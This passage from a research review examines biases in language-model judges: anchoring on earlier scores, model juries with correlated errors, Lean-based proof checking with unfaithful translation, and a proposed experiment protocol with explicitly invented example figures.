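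They then tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on one summarisation task:

| Prompt | Mean grade without the earlier score | Mean grade with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Analyse each criterion before grading | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
| Disregard earlier scores and attempt numbers | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

The last column shows that neither remedy reduced the effect. The warning raised grades given with the earlier score from 3.817 to 4.043, but it raised grades given without that score by slightly more, so the first increase alone could wrongly suggest that the warning worked. With the warning, grades still depended on whether there was an earlier score, but no longer on whether that score was high or low.

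The same warning worked better in a second experiment, in which GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories. A wrong label in the prompt reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. When the prompt included the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the label, although the uncertainty is about 5 points either way. Warnings can therefore help, but each one needs testing on the judge and task it will be used for. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant information out where possible.

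A reference answer is harder for a judge to ignore than a random score because it is usually correct. The experiment is also relevant to designs that show a judge its first verdict again before revealing the answer, since the first verdict may influence the second. Collecting the second verdict in a fresh session avoids this.

Asking judges for more structured reasoning has had mixed results. *Rethinking LLM Judges* reports that free-form reasoning before the grade often made judges less consistent, while structured reasoning often improved their agreement with human graders. In the table above, however, analysing each criterion in turn made GPT-4.1 more susceptible to the earlier score. Neither experiment tested structured prompts on flawed reasoning chains that reached correct answers.

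### Juries of models

Several judges may catch errors that one misses. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues had each juror list defects independently, without the reference answer. A moderator that could not see the problem or the chain then ran a debate. They scored the juries by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps flagged and the share of sound steps passed. On 200 olympiad-level solutions, a jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3, compared with about 69 for the best single copy and 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6. The jury cost $12.35 to run, compared with $79.13 for Claude Opus 4.6.

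Most of the gain came from pooling what the jurors found. Listing every defect any juror reported did nearly as well as debate, and sometimes better. Majority voting did much worse, because jurors rarely flagged exactly the same step.

Voting also adds little when judges make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth about as much as this number of independent judges:

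Effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise reports that mixing model families did not by itself make errors independent.

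The two results are compatible. Jurors searching a long chain can overlook different steps by chance, so combining their lists helps. But if all jurors tend to trust a chain that ends in a correct answer, adding more will not correct this. Wang and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for flawed chains with correct answers, so their gains may not extend to such chains.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a jury of three models designed to limit lenient grading. Each model grades a proof out of 7, and if the scores are within a point of each other, the lowest one counts. If they differ by more, the models see one another's evaluations and try to agree. People then reviewed every solution by hand, which suggests the organisers did not fully trust the jury. Taking the lowest score penalises sound proofs whenever one model is too harsh.

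### Formal proof checking

A proof assistant such as Lean checks mathematical inferences by fixed rules, so a correct final answer can't make the check more lenient. *Safe* (2025) uses Lean to check individual steps. For example, when a solver transforms an inequality, a language model writes a formal statement with the old inequality as the assumption and the new one as the goal, and the system tries to prove it. Some steps need no proof, and Lean can't handle others.

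The translation is the weak point. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) altered valid steps to make them invalid, then checked whether their translations were still provable. Many of them were, because the translator had silently corrected the error. In one example, a step about a number *x* with 3^*x* = 5 gave a value of 45, which the researchers changed to 51. The translator Kimina correctly treated *x* as a real number in the original step, but declared it a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the assumptions contradict each other and any statement can be proved from them, including the false value.

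All four translators trained for this task often silently corrected errors, and those best at translating valid steps did it most. General models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 did it much less. A translator can therefore reintroduce the leniency that a proof checker removes from judging.

Further checks can catch some of these cases. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) combines three. A language model compares the formal statement with the original, partly by translating the formal statement back into English. A numerical check then tests the statement, and a vacuity check looks for proofs that succeed for empty reasons, as in the example with 51. *FaithSieve* (2026) has a model score whether the objects, the direction of the implication and other features match, and rejects the statement if any critical score is too low. Both methods still depend partly on a language model's judgement.

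A checker that looks only for wrong steps also passes incomplete proofs whose steps are all correct. Experts reviewed 137 proofs from user studies of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that combines written proofs with Lean, and found 24 such proofs.

### A protocol for one evaluation

Ling and colleagues tested the solver effect and the judge effect on different material, so they could not see how the two combine. An experiment that crosses them could run as follows:

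1. Choose questions that the solver sometimes gets wrong, and have experts check the reference answers.
2. Have the solver write one chain per question without the answer and one with it. Remove any mention of having seen the answer.
3. Have the judge pass or flag every chain twice, in fresh sessions, with and without the answer, and name the first wrong step. Mix the conditions in random order, because companies sometimes update models without notice.
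4. Have experts label each chain as sound or flawed and mark the first error, without knowing how the solver produced it. They should record a label before they see the reference answer.
5. Fix the comparisons in advance, and compute intervals by resampling whole questions.

The experts' task should be simple. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a chain contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained it. A separate coherence rating was nearly useless because 92% of the ratings were the same.

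All the numbers in the following example are invented. The solver writes 1,000 chains without the answer and 1,000 with it:

| Kind of chain | Written without the answer | Written with the answer | Passed by answer-blind judge | Passed by answer-aware judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, correct answer | 450 | 550 | 80% | 92% |
| Flawed, correct answer | 100 | 400 | 50% | 67% |
| Flawed, wrong answer | 450 | 50 | 20% | 2% |

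Multiplying the counts by the pass rates gives the four overall results:

| Chains | Actually sound | Answer-blind judge passes | Answer-aware judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without the answer | 45% | 50% | 49% |
| Written with the answer | 55% | 65% | 77.5% |

The differences estimate the following:

- **Solver effect:** 65 − 50 = 15 points. The share of sound chains rose by 10 points, so 5 of the 15 are inflation.
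- **Judge effect on ordinary chains:** 49 − 50 = −1 point.
- **Judge effect on answer-conditioned chains:** 77.5 − 65 = 12.5 points.
- **Interaction:** 12.5 − (−1) = 13.5 points, the amount by which the judge effect grows when the solver has also seen the answer.

The overall effect is only −1 point because stricter verdicts on chains with wrong answers offset a 17-point rise in the pass rate for flawed chains with correct answers. The interaction arises because more of the answer-conditioned chains reach the correct answer. It does not mean that the judge treats those chains differently, since its pass rate for each kind of chain is the same in both groups.

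Only part of the 12.5 points is inflation. Among the answer-conditioned chains, the answer-aware judge passes 66 more sound chains, which corrects false alarms, and 68 more flawed chains with correct answers, which is inflation. It also passes 9 fewer chains with wrong answers. Without expert labels, an experiment would show only the total.

### How many flawed chains with correct answers are needed

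The result that matters most is the change in how often the judge flags flawed chains with correct answers. In the physics experiment, this was −0.083 across eight judges, with a margin of error of 0.113 from 24 chains. If new chains were similar and spread across questions in the same way, the margin would shrink with the square root of their number:

Margin with *n* chains ≈ 0.113 × √(24/*n*)

| Flawed chains with correct answers | Margin | 95% interval if the change is still −0.083 |
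|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.113 | −0.196 to +0.030 |
| 50 | 0.078 | −0.161 to −0.005 |
| 100 | 0.055 | −0.138 to −0.028 |
| 200 | 0.039 | −0.122 to −0.044 |

The experiment cannot distinguish a substantial loss from a small gain with only 24 chains. With 200, it can show that judges became more lenient and roughly by how much. About 90 chains would give an 80% chance of detecting a true change of this size.

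A single judge gives noisier results than the average of eight. Let *b* be the share of these chains that it flags only without the answer, and *d* the share that it flags only with the answer. With one chain per question,

Margin = 1.96 × √{[*b* + *d* − (*b* − *d*)²] / *n*}

In the invented example, the share of chains flagged falls from 50% to 33%, which would happen if *b* were 0.22 and *d* were 0.05. With 24 chains, the margin is 0.20, so even this 17-point drop would be uncertain, with an interval from −0.37 to +0.03 that includes zero. With 200 chains, the margin is 0.07 and the interval would be −0.24 to −0.10.

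To collect 200 such chains at the rate in the physics experiment, solvers would have to write about 1,975 chains for some 660 questions, and experts would have to read the roughly 1,280 that ended correctly. Only 2 of the 237 physics chains combined a failed argument with a correct answer, so collecting 200 of that kind would take about 23,700 chains. Choosing questions on which a common mistake gives the right answer, as with 16/64, would be far more efficient. In the school data that Imran and Bulathwela studied, two such questions supplied most of the cases.
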